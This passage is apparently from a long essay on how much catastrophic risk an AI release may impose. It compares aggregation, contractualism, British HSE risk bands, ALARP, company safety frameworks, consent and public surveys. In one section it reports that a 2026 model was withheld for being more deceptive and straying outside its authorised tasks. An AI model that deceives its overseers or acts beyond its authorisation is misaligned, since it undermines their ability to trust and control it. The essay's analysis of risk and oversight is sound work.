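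In the example release, each exposed non-user's complaint is 100 times as strong as each user's. If the users' complaints are relevant, we add up the complaints on each side and release the model, since the totals favour release by 100 to 10. Otherwise the company must withhold it. In Amy's case, Fischer and his co-author thought a ratio of 50 to 1 was probably too large, which suggests withholding the model. But both risks in the example are small. Steuwer thinks we should spare a million people the loss of fifteen minutes of football before removing a 1 in 40 million risk of death from one person. It seems odd to disregard all the weaker complaints when the strongest is itself minor.

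Partial aggregation works better for the shared risk. At the aggregator's limit of 1.25 in 100 million, each user gains 8.75 in 100 million and each non-user loses 1.25 in 100 million. The ratio is 7 to 1, which is probably close enough for us to add the gains and losses. The seven billion non-users then lose as much in total as the billion users gain, so partial aggregation sets the same limit as the aggregator. If a ratio of 100 to 1 is too large for adding, partial aggregation combines the contractualist's strictness about the attack with the aggregator's greater caution about extinction.

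| View | Verdict if p is zero | Highest acceptable p once the attack risk is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | release | 1.25 in 100 million |
| Ex ante contractualism | withhold | 5 in 100 million |
| Ex post, discounted | release | 1 in 2 |
| Ex post, full weight for every possible death | withhold, if numbers break ties | zero |
| Ex ante partial aggregation | withhold, if 100 to 1 is too large a ratio | 1.25 in 100 million |

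This success depends on the users' gains being small. If the model were certain to save 100 known patients, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would not count against the patients' complaints, and the company could release the model even though the expected number of deaths would be 8,000.

Risk also makes partial aggregation inconsistent in ways that certainty does not. Joe Horton, one of the critics Curran cites, has argued that no such view can deal adequately with risk. One of Steuwer's examples shows the difficulty. Most people would let Bob Johnson lose his leg to stop a roulette wheel from killing ten random Californians. They would also vaccinate all 40 million Californians against a disease that causes a two-month limp, even though the vaccine would kill about ten of them. But a partial aggregator who must choose between preventing the limps and saving Bob's leg saves the leg,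 because a limp is too minor to count against it. The ten lives then matter more than the leg, the leg more than the limps, and the limps more than the ten lives. Steuwer avoids this circle by saving Bob's leg and letting the wheel kill ten people, since each Californian's risk is only 1 in 4 million. An aggregator avoids it by letting Bob lose his leg if the limps together outweigh that loss.

A partial aggregator must also decide whether to discount complaints before or after checking that they are relevant. Discounting first makes a small chance of extinction irrelevant to a near-certain death. Checking first avoids this, because every death is relevant to every other death. But Curran points out that it would also let the only inhabitant of a remote island block a new flight path that would save many passengers a lot of time, however small the risk of a plane crashing on the islander.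 Death is so much worse than delay that the passengers' complaints would be irrelevant. Curran thinks a plausible theory should not let a train run over someone to save its passengers a delay, and should at least permit us to work on preventing catastrophes. She suggests that there may be no theory that can consistently do both.

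## Regulators' two limits and the thresholds AI companies use

Safety regulators draw on more than one theory. They cap the risk any one person may face, whatever the benefits, and below the cap they weigh the cost of further safety measures against the harm those measures would prevent. In Britain, the cap for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. The example release would stay well under this cap but fail the separate limits on accidents that kill many people at once. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do and rarely state how much risk they will accept.

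### Three criteria and three bands

The British approach grew out of a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In 1986 the head of the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so for nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to the other industries HSE regulates.

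HSE describes three criteria that regulators use. An equity criterion starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which in practice usually means a limit on the risk that any one person may be exposed to. A utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

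HSE thinks none of the three criteria, equity, utility and technology, works everywhere. Equity can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at great expense. Utility sets no upper limit on risk, but HSE believes society rejects some risks because harm is too likely, or because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". A strict technology criterion would require a furniture factory to be as clean as a factory that makes medicines.

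HSE therefore combines the three criteria in a framework with three bands:

| Band | Yearly chance of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 10,000 | reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and review it periodically |
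| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. Equity determines the top band and utility mostly governs the other two. Technology matters in all three, because HSE expects operators at least to match established good practice, whatever their risk estimates. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society will live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly. The term does not imply that everyone would agree to the risk.

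HSE chose the lower limit because one in a million is very small compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. The upper limits reflect international agreements and the activities that were hardest to control, and they rarely make a difference. Even in construction, about 1 in 21,000 workers died in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

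The cap is also not absolute. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), repeats the same figures but allows an old plant that exceeds the cap to keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors would then expect a plan to reduce it later. ONR notes that its risk framework has no legal status. The legal duty is to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable.

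In the example release, each exposed non-user faces an added risk of 1 in 100,000 per year. That is a tenth of the cap and ten times the lower limit, so it falls in the middle band. The release could go ahead if the company had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

The cap matters when a few people bear most of the danger. In the earlier variation, an aggregator approved the release even though a thousand people each faced a 9% chance of death. That risk is 900 times the cap, so HSE would forbid the release. The cap also does not rise with the benefits. If the model saved 900 lives a year instead of 100, an aggregator would accept up to a 90% chance of an attack on the hospitals and water systems. Under HSE's cap, the limit would stay at 10%, because each of the million non-users would then face a risk of 1 in 10,000.

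HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most developments where residents would face a risk above 10 in a million per year, and the non-users in the example face exactly 10 in a million. It applies different criteria to hospitals and schools because the people there are more vulnerable. HSE is strict because refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing development safer. This reason applies only partly to the example, because although the company has not released its model yet, withholding it would lead to 90 deaths.

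### As low as reasonably practicable

The word "practicable" comes from the law on workplace safety. In a judgment quoted by HSE, the court said an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. ONR does not consider whether an operator can afford the measure, and holds small companies to the same standard as large ones.

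How gross the disproportion must be is less clear. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry has in practice used a factor of 10 at the upper limit and 1 at the lower limit. So near the upper limit, an operator may refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times what the reduction in risk is worth.

The company in the example has put every available safeguard in place, but it could still delay the release. Each month of delay would mean about eight fewer lives saved by the model. Suppose the hospitals and water systems needed two months to repair their software, after which there would be no danger of an attack. Waiting would lose about 17 lives and save ten, so an aggregator would release the model now. In the middle of the band, a factor of about 3 seems reasonable. The company would then have to accept the loss of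 up to 30 lives to avoid ten deaths, and so wait up to three and a half months.

This calculation assumes that lives lost through delay count as part of the sacrifice. If only the company's own money and trouble counted, the duty to wait could be even stricter. A high factor has much the same effect as the extra weight a prioritarian gives to the worse off. But a prioritarian gives people this weight because their lives are going badly, whereas under ALARP they get it because someone else's activity puts them at risk.

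The Taskforce thinks ALARP often leads to waste. During the British assessment of one reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. An inspector's objection to the reactor's fuel pool led to several alternative proposals, including a 230-metre ramp that would have meant redesigning the whole site. The regulator eventually accepted the original design. The Taskforce says operators seldom compare costs and benefits in numbers and often find it easier to add another safeguard than to argue that it is unnecessary.

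The Taskforce wants the government to replace gross disproportion with a test of proportionality. Regulators would consider the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost of preventing it, and whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. This would bring the rule closer to aggregation, since the benefits of the activity would count explicitly and the bias towards safety would be weaker. A Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, had already called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law, though lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding.

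It is not yet clear how much will change. The government accepted all the Taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. But only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by September 2026, according to an assessment reported in Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). Before the review came out, HSE (2025) said it did not intend to change its framework's principles. ONR plans to publish its own final principles in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

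American regulators may go further. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing its similar requirement, to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", with a "graded approach" to managing doses, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks 'clarity' in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), the NRC's Ho Nieh compares the current rule to telling motorists on a road with a 55 mph limit that they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Drivers, police officers and courts would all disagree about what that meant.

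Nieh is right that an open-ended duty is hard to follow and enforce. But we expect drivers to slow down in fog, even if they are already below the speed limit. The NRC still accepts the linear model of radiation risk, in which even a small dose carries some risk. If that is correct, it is still worth reducing doses below the limit when doing so is cheap.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

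A cap on individual risk does not limit how many people may die in a single accident. HSE therefore proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this limit on the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged it just tolerable after some improvements.

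ONR's draft sets a stricter limit for nuclear sites. The total chance of accidents that cause 100 or more deaths from radiation should be no higher than 1 in 100,000 per year. Inspectors should not press for improvements if the chance is below 1 in 10 million per year.

Regulators agree much less about societal risk than about individual risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that many use the same figure for individual deaths, 1 in a million per year, but the acceptable chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths varies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The last column of the table compares the upper limits with the 1% yearly chance of an attack in the example release.

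| Regulator and activity | Deaths in one event | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable or low priority below (per year) | How far the example exceeds the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, major industrial sites | 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | not given | 50 times |
| UK Health and Safety Commission, transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 times |
| ONR draft, nuclear sites | 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
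| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 10 million times |

The example release exceeds all of these limits. HSE warns that its limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and a cyberattack differs even more. But none of the regulators in the table accepts anything close to a 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. To meet the British limit for transport, the company would have to reduce the chance of an attack to 0.01%. The ex ante contractualist requires the same reduction because of the risk to each non-user, rather than because many people might die together.

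Individual limits are even less suitable for a global catastrophe. If everyone alive faced a risk of death just below 1 in 10,000, nobody's risk would exceed HSE's cap, but the expected number of deaths would be about 800,000. ONR's societal limit is not much help either, because the same limit applies whether 100 people die or 8 billion.

One could extend HSE's limit by requiring larger accidents to be proportionally rarer. A 1 in 5,000 annual chance of fifty deaths amounts to 0.01 expected deaths per year. For an event that would kill 8 billion people, the limit on p would then be about 1.2 in a trillion, which is 9,000 times stricter than the aggregator's limit. Like Kent's figure from radiation policy, this calculation applies a rule for a single site to the whole world and ignores the benefits of the technology.

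### Whether the mixture is principled

HSE says its framework resembles how people treat everyday risks, ignoring some, refusing others, and weighing the rest against the benefits. A more philosophical defence is that the cap prevents a company from sacrificing a few people for small gains to many others, which is the most troubling feature of aggregation. Below the cap, weighing costs and benefits avoids the moral gridlock that threatens ex post contractualism.

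However, neither aggregation nor contractualism supports a fixed cap of 1 in 10,000. A contractualist's limit depends on what other people would lose if the model were withheld. Suppose a model gave each user an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the year and exposed each non-user to a 1 in 5,000 chance of death. The users would have the stronger complaints, so an ex ante contractualist would permit the release, but HSE's cap would forbid it. When the benefits are as small as in the earlier example, the contractualist's limit is a thousand times lower than the cap.

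An aggregator could accept the cap as a rule of thumb, since a very high individual risk often means that someone has overlooked a cheap precaution or underestimated the danger. But they would have to abandon it whenever the benefits were clearly large enough.

The cap also creates an abrupt change, since the benefits normally make no difference at a risk of 1 in 9,000 but can justify the activity at 1 in 11,000. The sliding factor for gross disproportion makes the change slightly less abrupt, but even a factor of ten is much less strict than a ban.

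The general structure is therefore easier to defend than the numbers. Koessler and colleagues report that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few have carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The Canvey Island limit reflects what ministers were willing to tolerate in one place. It is useful evidence about political judgment, but it gives a Swiss regulator or an AI company little reason to choose the same figure.

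### Setting a risk threshold for AI

Koessler and colleagues suggest that copying risk thresholds from other industries may not work for AI, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. In that case, a systematic analysis would have to settle three trade-offs.

The most basic trade-off is between harms and benefits. Larger benefits can justify a less strict threshold, but someone has to measure them. Maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue is a poor measure for AI because it may leave out fundamental scientific advances. It would also give almost no value to a model that people can download for free.

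A company could relax its risk threshold when safeguards are expensive, or it could follow HSE and set one limit that applies whatever the cost, with an ALARP duty below it. The advantage of a fixed limit is that a company cannot raise the maximum risk by showing that safety is expensive.

A company that is unsure how dangerous a model is must also decide which mistake it would rather risk. A stricter threshold makes it more likely to block a harmless model and less likely to release a dangerous one. Someone drawn to maximin will worry much more about releasing a dangerous model, while an aggregator will compare the two mistakes by how likely each is and how bad it would be.

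How a company divides risks into categories also affects how much risk it accepts in total. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches, namely explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the sum of the old limits. AI companies usually treat biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as separate categories. If a company accepted a small risk in each, it would also need to check the sum.

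Koessler and colleagues recommend that for now risk thresholds should inform release decisions but not determine them, mainly because risk estimates for AI are unreliable. A strict rule would also encourage companies to produce low estimates. A company could make this harder by dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, for example, one might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining the material. Crossing the threshold could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically blocking the release.

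This is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it makes a threshold less useful. Koessler and colleagues also argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. If the limit only informs the decision, the company can still do that. Letting a regulator veto a release above the threshold, which they mention as an option, would be a stronger safeguard.

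### What companies and laws limit

Few companies have adopted risk thresholds of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

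These scores cover written commitments, and a company might act more or less carefully than its framework requires. Choosing the criteria also involves judgment, and three of the researchers helped develop the model of good risk management that the criteria are based on. But the finding about risk tolerance depends little on the scoring system, because a reader can easily check whether a framework gives a probability and a severity of harm.

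The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all relied on if-then commitments to strengthen safeguards once a model reached a listed capability. None of the three had a formula for how much benefit could justify a given risk. But all three allowed for what rivals might do:

- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.
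- OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

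A limit that stays the same whatever a model's benefits resembles HSE's equity criterion, or a precautionary rule against catastrophes. The exceptions that depend on rivals' conduct fit aggregation better, because an aggregator counts only the difference a release makes. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

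Legislators have mostly left the choice of limit to the companies. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. It is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, under which they set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if a model meets them. The Act requires safety measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk. This resembles the middle band of HSE's framework, but the Act sets no numerical cap above it.

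California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law does not set a maximum probability, so it does not correspond closely to any of the ethical theories. It gives the public some of the information they need to object to a risk, but no one can block a release by objecting.

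These definitions give different results for the example release. The attack would kill 1,000 people, far more than SB 53's minimum of 50. But SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal closely directs might not qualify. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so 1,000 deaths might fall just short. The EU Code requires companies to assess cyberattacks as a systemic risk, but lets them decide whether a 1% chance is acceptable.

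Regulators could make progress without reliable risk estimates by following HSE's emphasis on good practice. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if on each criterion it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve companies had already committed to. A regulator could require every company to match these practices unless it could show that one was unsuitable. This would be a technology criterion, and it would have the weakness that the Taskforce found in nuclear power, where inspectors and operators came to treat good practice as compulsory and standards rose even when the risk did not. In AI, that seems a smaller danger than leaving standards as they are, because most companies are far below the best existing practice.

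### Two release decisions in 2026

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

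This suggests that a company's own limits can stop a release despite strong commercial pressure. But the limit concerned the model's behaviour, not the probability of a particular harm. That makes it hard to compare the limit with HSE's, or to tell how much risk OpenAI would have accepted from a model that narrowly passed.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November depended on a capability threshold. The company judged that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns help with weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning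 of a sudden jump in ability.

Under a two-limit system, Anthropic would have to stay below the higher threshold and also show that any further safeguard against biological misuse would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk was worth. To show this, it would need at least a rough estimate of how likely such misuse was and how many people it might kill.

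## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf

A company could apply any of these theories or rules without asking the people it endangers. Critics object that no calculation entitles a company to endanger people without asking them. Giving every person a veto would stop almost any large project, so most practical proposals involve elected governments or regulators. The limited survey evidence suggests that much of the public would accept less risk than some of the calculations allow.

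### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, so you would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

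Häggström points out three differences between Altman's case and the driver's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. The possible benefits and harms are both far greater, since the model might do a great deal of good but might also kill eight billion people. Altman had asked almost none of the people whose lives he might be risking, whereas the driver asked the passengers. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

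The third clearly does, but the other two are less certain, because an unknown probability might be far below 1% and higher stakes include larger benefits. The taxi case is also an imperfect test of consent, because the jump is such a bad bargain. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens life by almost five months on average, and no theory would justify that for the sake of five minutes. Suppose instead that the passengers are badly injured and that jumping the bridge to reach a hospital would improve each one's chance of survival. If they are awake and the driver jumps without asking, they can still complain that the choice was theirs to make, even though jumping was a good choice.

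### A veto for every person

Medicine takes this complaint seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a single patient with no medical training can veto some treatments against the will of many expert doctors.

Häggström borrows a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about extending informed consent to large projects. If everyone affected has a veto, one person can stop a project that billions of others want, and technological progress would more or less end. Without a veto, the procedure may be worthwhile, but Hansson thinks we should not call it informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

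Hansson also has doubts about borrowing informed consent from medicine because it is often impossible to say exactly who is affected, and because it asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should have had a part in shaping it. In the example release, the people who depend on the vulnerable hospitals might not object to the model at all if the company waited two months for the hospitals to repair their software, but the company would not learn this from a yes-or-no question.

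Hansson's own view lies between giving each person a veto over risks and simply adding up everyone's risks and benefits. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he considers a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh its total risk to health. The neighbours bear all of the risk and get little of the benefit, and he finds it implausible that other people's gains could simply cancel their loss. But an absolute right not to be put at risk would make society impossible, since nobody could drive a car through a town where other people live. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

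Driving passes this test fairly easily, because most of the people whom cars endanger also benefit from road transport. The example release fails it, because the exposed non-users get nothing from the model. The company might reply that they gain from AI in general, or from a society that allows new technology. This reply has some merit, but a company could use it to excuse almost any risk, so it would need to show that the benefits to non-users outweigh the risk to them.

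### Agreement that nobody actually gave

Social contract theories offer a way to avoid the veto. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes actual consent, which would let any member of society block a risk, from hypothetical consent, which depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Harsanyi's equal-chance argument, Rawls's veil of ignorance and Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection all rely on hypothetical consent.

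Doctors rely on hypothetical agreement too when they treat an unconscious patient, because they assume the patient would want to live. They may not do so when the patient is awake and able to answer. The people exposed to an AI release are able to answer. A company cannot question all eight billion of them, but it could consult a sample or leave the decision to their representatives. Hypothetical agreement can show that a release is reasonable, but not that anyone authorised it. If the company itself judges what people would have agreed to, it is still deciding alone.

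### Acceptance by users

Alternatively, people might accept a technology by choosing to use it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, came close to this view in *Should GPT exist?* (2023). Some people had asked who gave AI companies the right to release their models on an unsuspecting world. Aaronson answered that one could ask the same about the printing press, electric power, cars and the internet, and he asked by what right anyone would now take the models away.

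His examples do show that societies have usually let inventors go ahead without a vote. But users can accept risks only for themselves. Even if a billion people signed up for the model in the example release, their consent would not cover a patient who never used it.

Signing up to use a model does not show that users accept the risk of a global catastrophe. Someone who refuses to use the model faces the same chance p of dying in one as someone who uses it every day. Even a person who thinks p is much too high has good reason to sign up, because refusing would give up the benefit without removing the danger. Sales are reasonable evidence that people want a product, but almost no evidence that they accept a risk they cannot avoid by going without it.

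### Regulators and voters

Regulators have a better claim than companies, because they get their powers from elected governments. HSE based its limit for accidents that kill many people on a risk at Canvey Island that Parliament had discussed and ministers had judged tolerable. A few people made that decision, but voters could remove them.

Expert knowledge alone does not give a regulator the authority to accept a risk on everyone's behalf. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) separates assessing a risk from deciding whether to accept it, and argues that acceptable thresholds for AI require democratic deliberation. It cites Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who associated decision-making by technical experts with autocratic societies. The objection is stronger against a company's safety team, which voters did not appoint.

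Companies could also consult the public themselves. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) objects that Anthropic makes political choices for everyone else when it writes the principles its models follow, and recommends public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that such processes are in companies' interest because they would do them less harm than a forced break-up or a collapse in public trust. They might also help rivals in a race show one another that their intentions are good. However, an assembly's approval could count as permission only if the assembly had the power to stop a release, since a company that can ignore the result has only asked for advice.

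Häggström wants more than consultation. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

Majority rule gives odd results for the example release. Suppose everyone alive votes and cares only about their own survival. If p is zero, the billion users vote for release, the million exposed non-users vote against, and the nearly seven billion others have no reason to vote. The release passes by a thousand to one, and would still pass if each exposed non-user faced a 50% chance of death. If p is above zero, even by one in a trillion, all seven billion non-users have a reason to vote against, and the release fails by seven to one.

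Real voters care about other people, so the results would be less stark than this. But a majority can still approve a terrible risk to a small group, which is a good reason to combine a vote with a cap on individual risk like HSE's. A majority can also block a risk far smaller than the ones its members take every day.

The winner of a national election could hardly claim that it had settled how much risk from AI to accept. Americans make up about 4% of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out nearly everyone at risk. Voters also rarely choose a government because of its views on AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, discussed in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two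 most important issues.

### The Faust parameter

Even if everyone took part, they would disagree about how much risk to accept. Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of an existential catastrophe they would accept for humanity to learn whatever answers exist to its greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% chance of it would mean 160 million expected deaths.

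Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was not, but gave about the same figure for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with extreme caution.

Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. He won't name his own figure, but says it is well below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. He also warns against applying this accepted level of risk to each new model separately, since the risks would add up.

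The broader definition leaves out what Aaronson would get in return for accepting the risk. Someone might accept a 2% risk to learn what came before the Big Bang, but almost no risk for a model that writes better office reports. A company therefore cannot use his figure to defend an ordinary release. Other people would also die in the catastrophe, and they may care much less about the answers than he does.

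When people tolerate different levels of risk, the limit depends heavily on who decides. If everyone has a veto, the most cautious person sets the limit for the whole world. If each company follows its own chief executive's tolerance, the boldest chief executive sets it, because a single reckless release can endanger everyone. A limit set at the median tolerance falls between these two, but it could expose up to half of humanity to more risk than they would accept.

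The people who build AI may well be more willing than average to take risks. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked respondents to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and found that support for further AI development rose with each point. The survey was not of developers, but people who dislike risk are probably not the keenest to work at a frontier company.

### What the public would accept

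Most surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is, or who should deal with it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, asked for the chance that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two", and whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might find that risk intolerable or might think the benefits justify it, so these answers cannot be used to set a limit on acceptable risk.

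A survey of 933 Australians in 2025 came closer. According to Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, it found that:

- half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay
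- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation

The answer about delay conflicts with Bostrom's calculation for people alive today. If the risk falls tenfold in ten years, r is about 0.23 in his formula, and waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 9.5%. At 5%, launching at once is better under the formula, but four in five Australians would rather wait a decade. They might answer differently if offered a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The survey is still better evidence for Häggström's claim about people's preferences than his own guess. He was too pessimistic, though, in doubting that the average person would accept even a 1% risk, because if half refuse it, many of the others presumably accept it.

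The answers are also hard to reconcile. Noetel says commercial flights kill about 150 people a year. If "as safe as aviation" means no more expected deaths than that, p must stay below about 1.9 in 100 million a year, which is close to the aggregator's limit for the example release. But many of the people who wanted aviation's safety record must also have been willing to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is about 500,000 times higher. They probably did not work out what either answer implied. A government that asked the public how much risk to accept would get very different numbers depending on whether the question mentioned aeroplanes or longer lives.

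Information can also change people's views quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies were left largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% before the talk to about 70% afterwards. Among those who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

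The audience chose to come, and one speaker had argued mainly for one side, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider public. They do show that Häggström's demand for a well-informed electorate depends heavily on how voters are informed. If an hour's discussion can move people this far, whoever chooses the speakers has a lot of influence over how much risk people agree to.

Survey respondents agree much more on who should not decide alone. Only 23% of the Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults and found that 65%, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. These findings support stricter public control but don't establish what level of risk is acceptable.

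### Whether developers share the public's values

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that the public should worry about developers' ethics as well as their appetite for risk. It says that many influential people in AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AI systems could be conscious and far happier than people, this view might favour replacing humanity with them. The essay raises the concern that some developers would therefore risk human extinction to create a future full of happy machines, though most of the public would reject that gamble.

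The evidence for this is thin. The essay's only figures for AI professionals are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He thinks about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. The rest of the evidence is quotations and personal ties, such as marriages between people at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, which the essay calls utilitarian-aligned. The essay cites no survey of developers or the public, and concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

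A utilitarian could also reply that the theory usually recommends more caution about extinction. Counting future generations made the aggregator's limit on extinction risk far stricter. AI Frontiers would answer that happy machines could replace those generations, but this matters only for a catastrophe that leaves such machines behind. A utilitarian would consider an engineered pandemic that ended civilisation as terrible as anyone else would.

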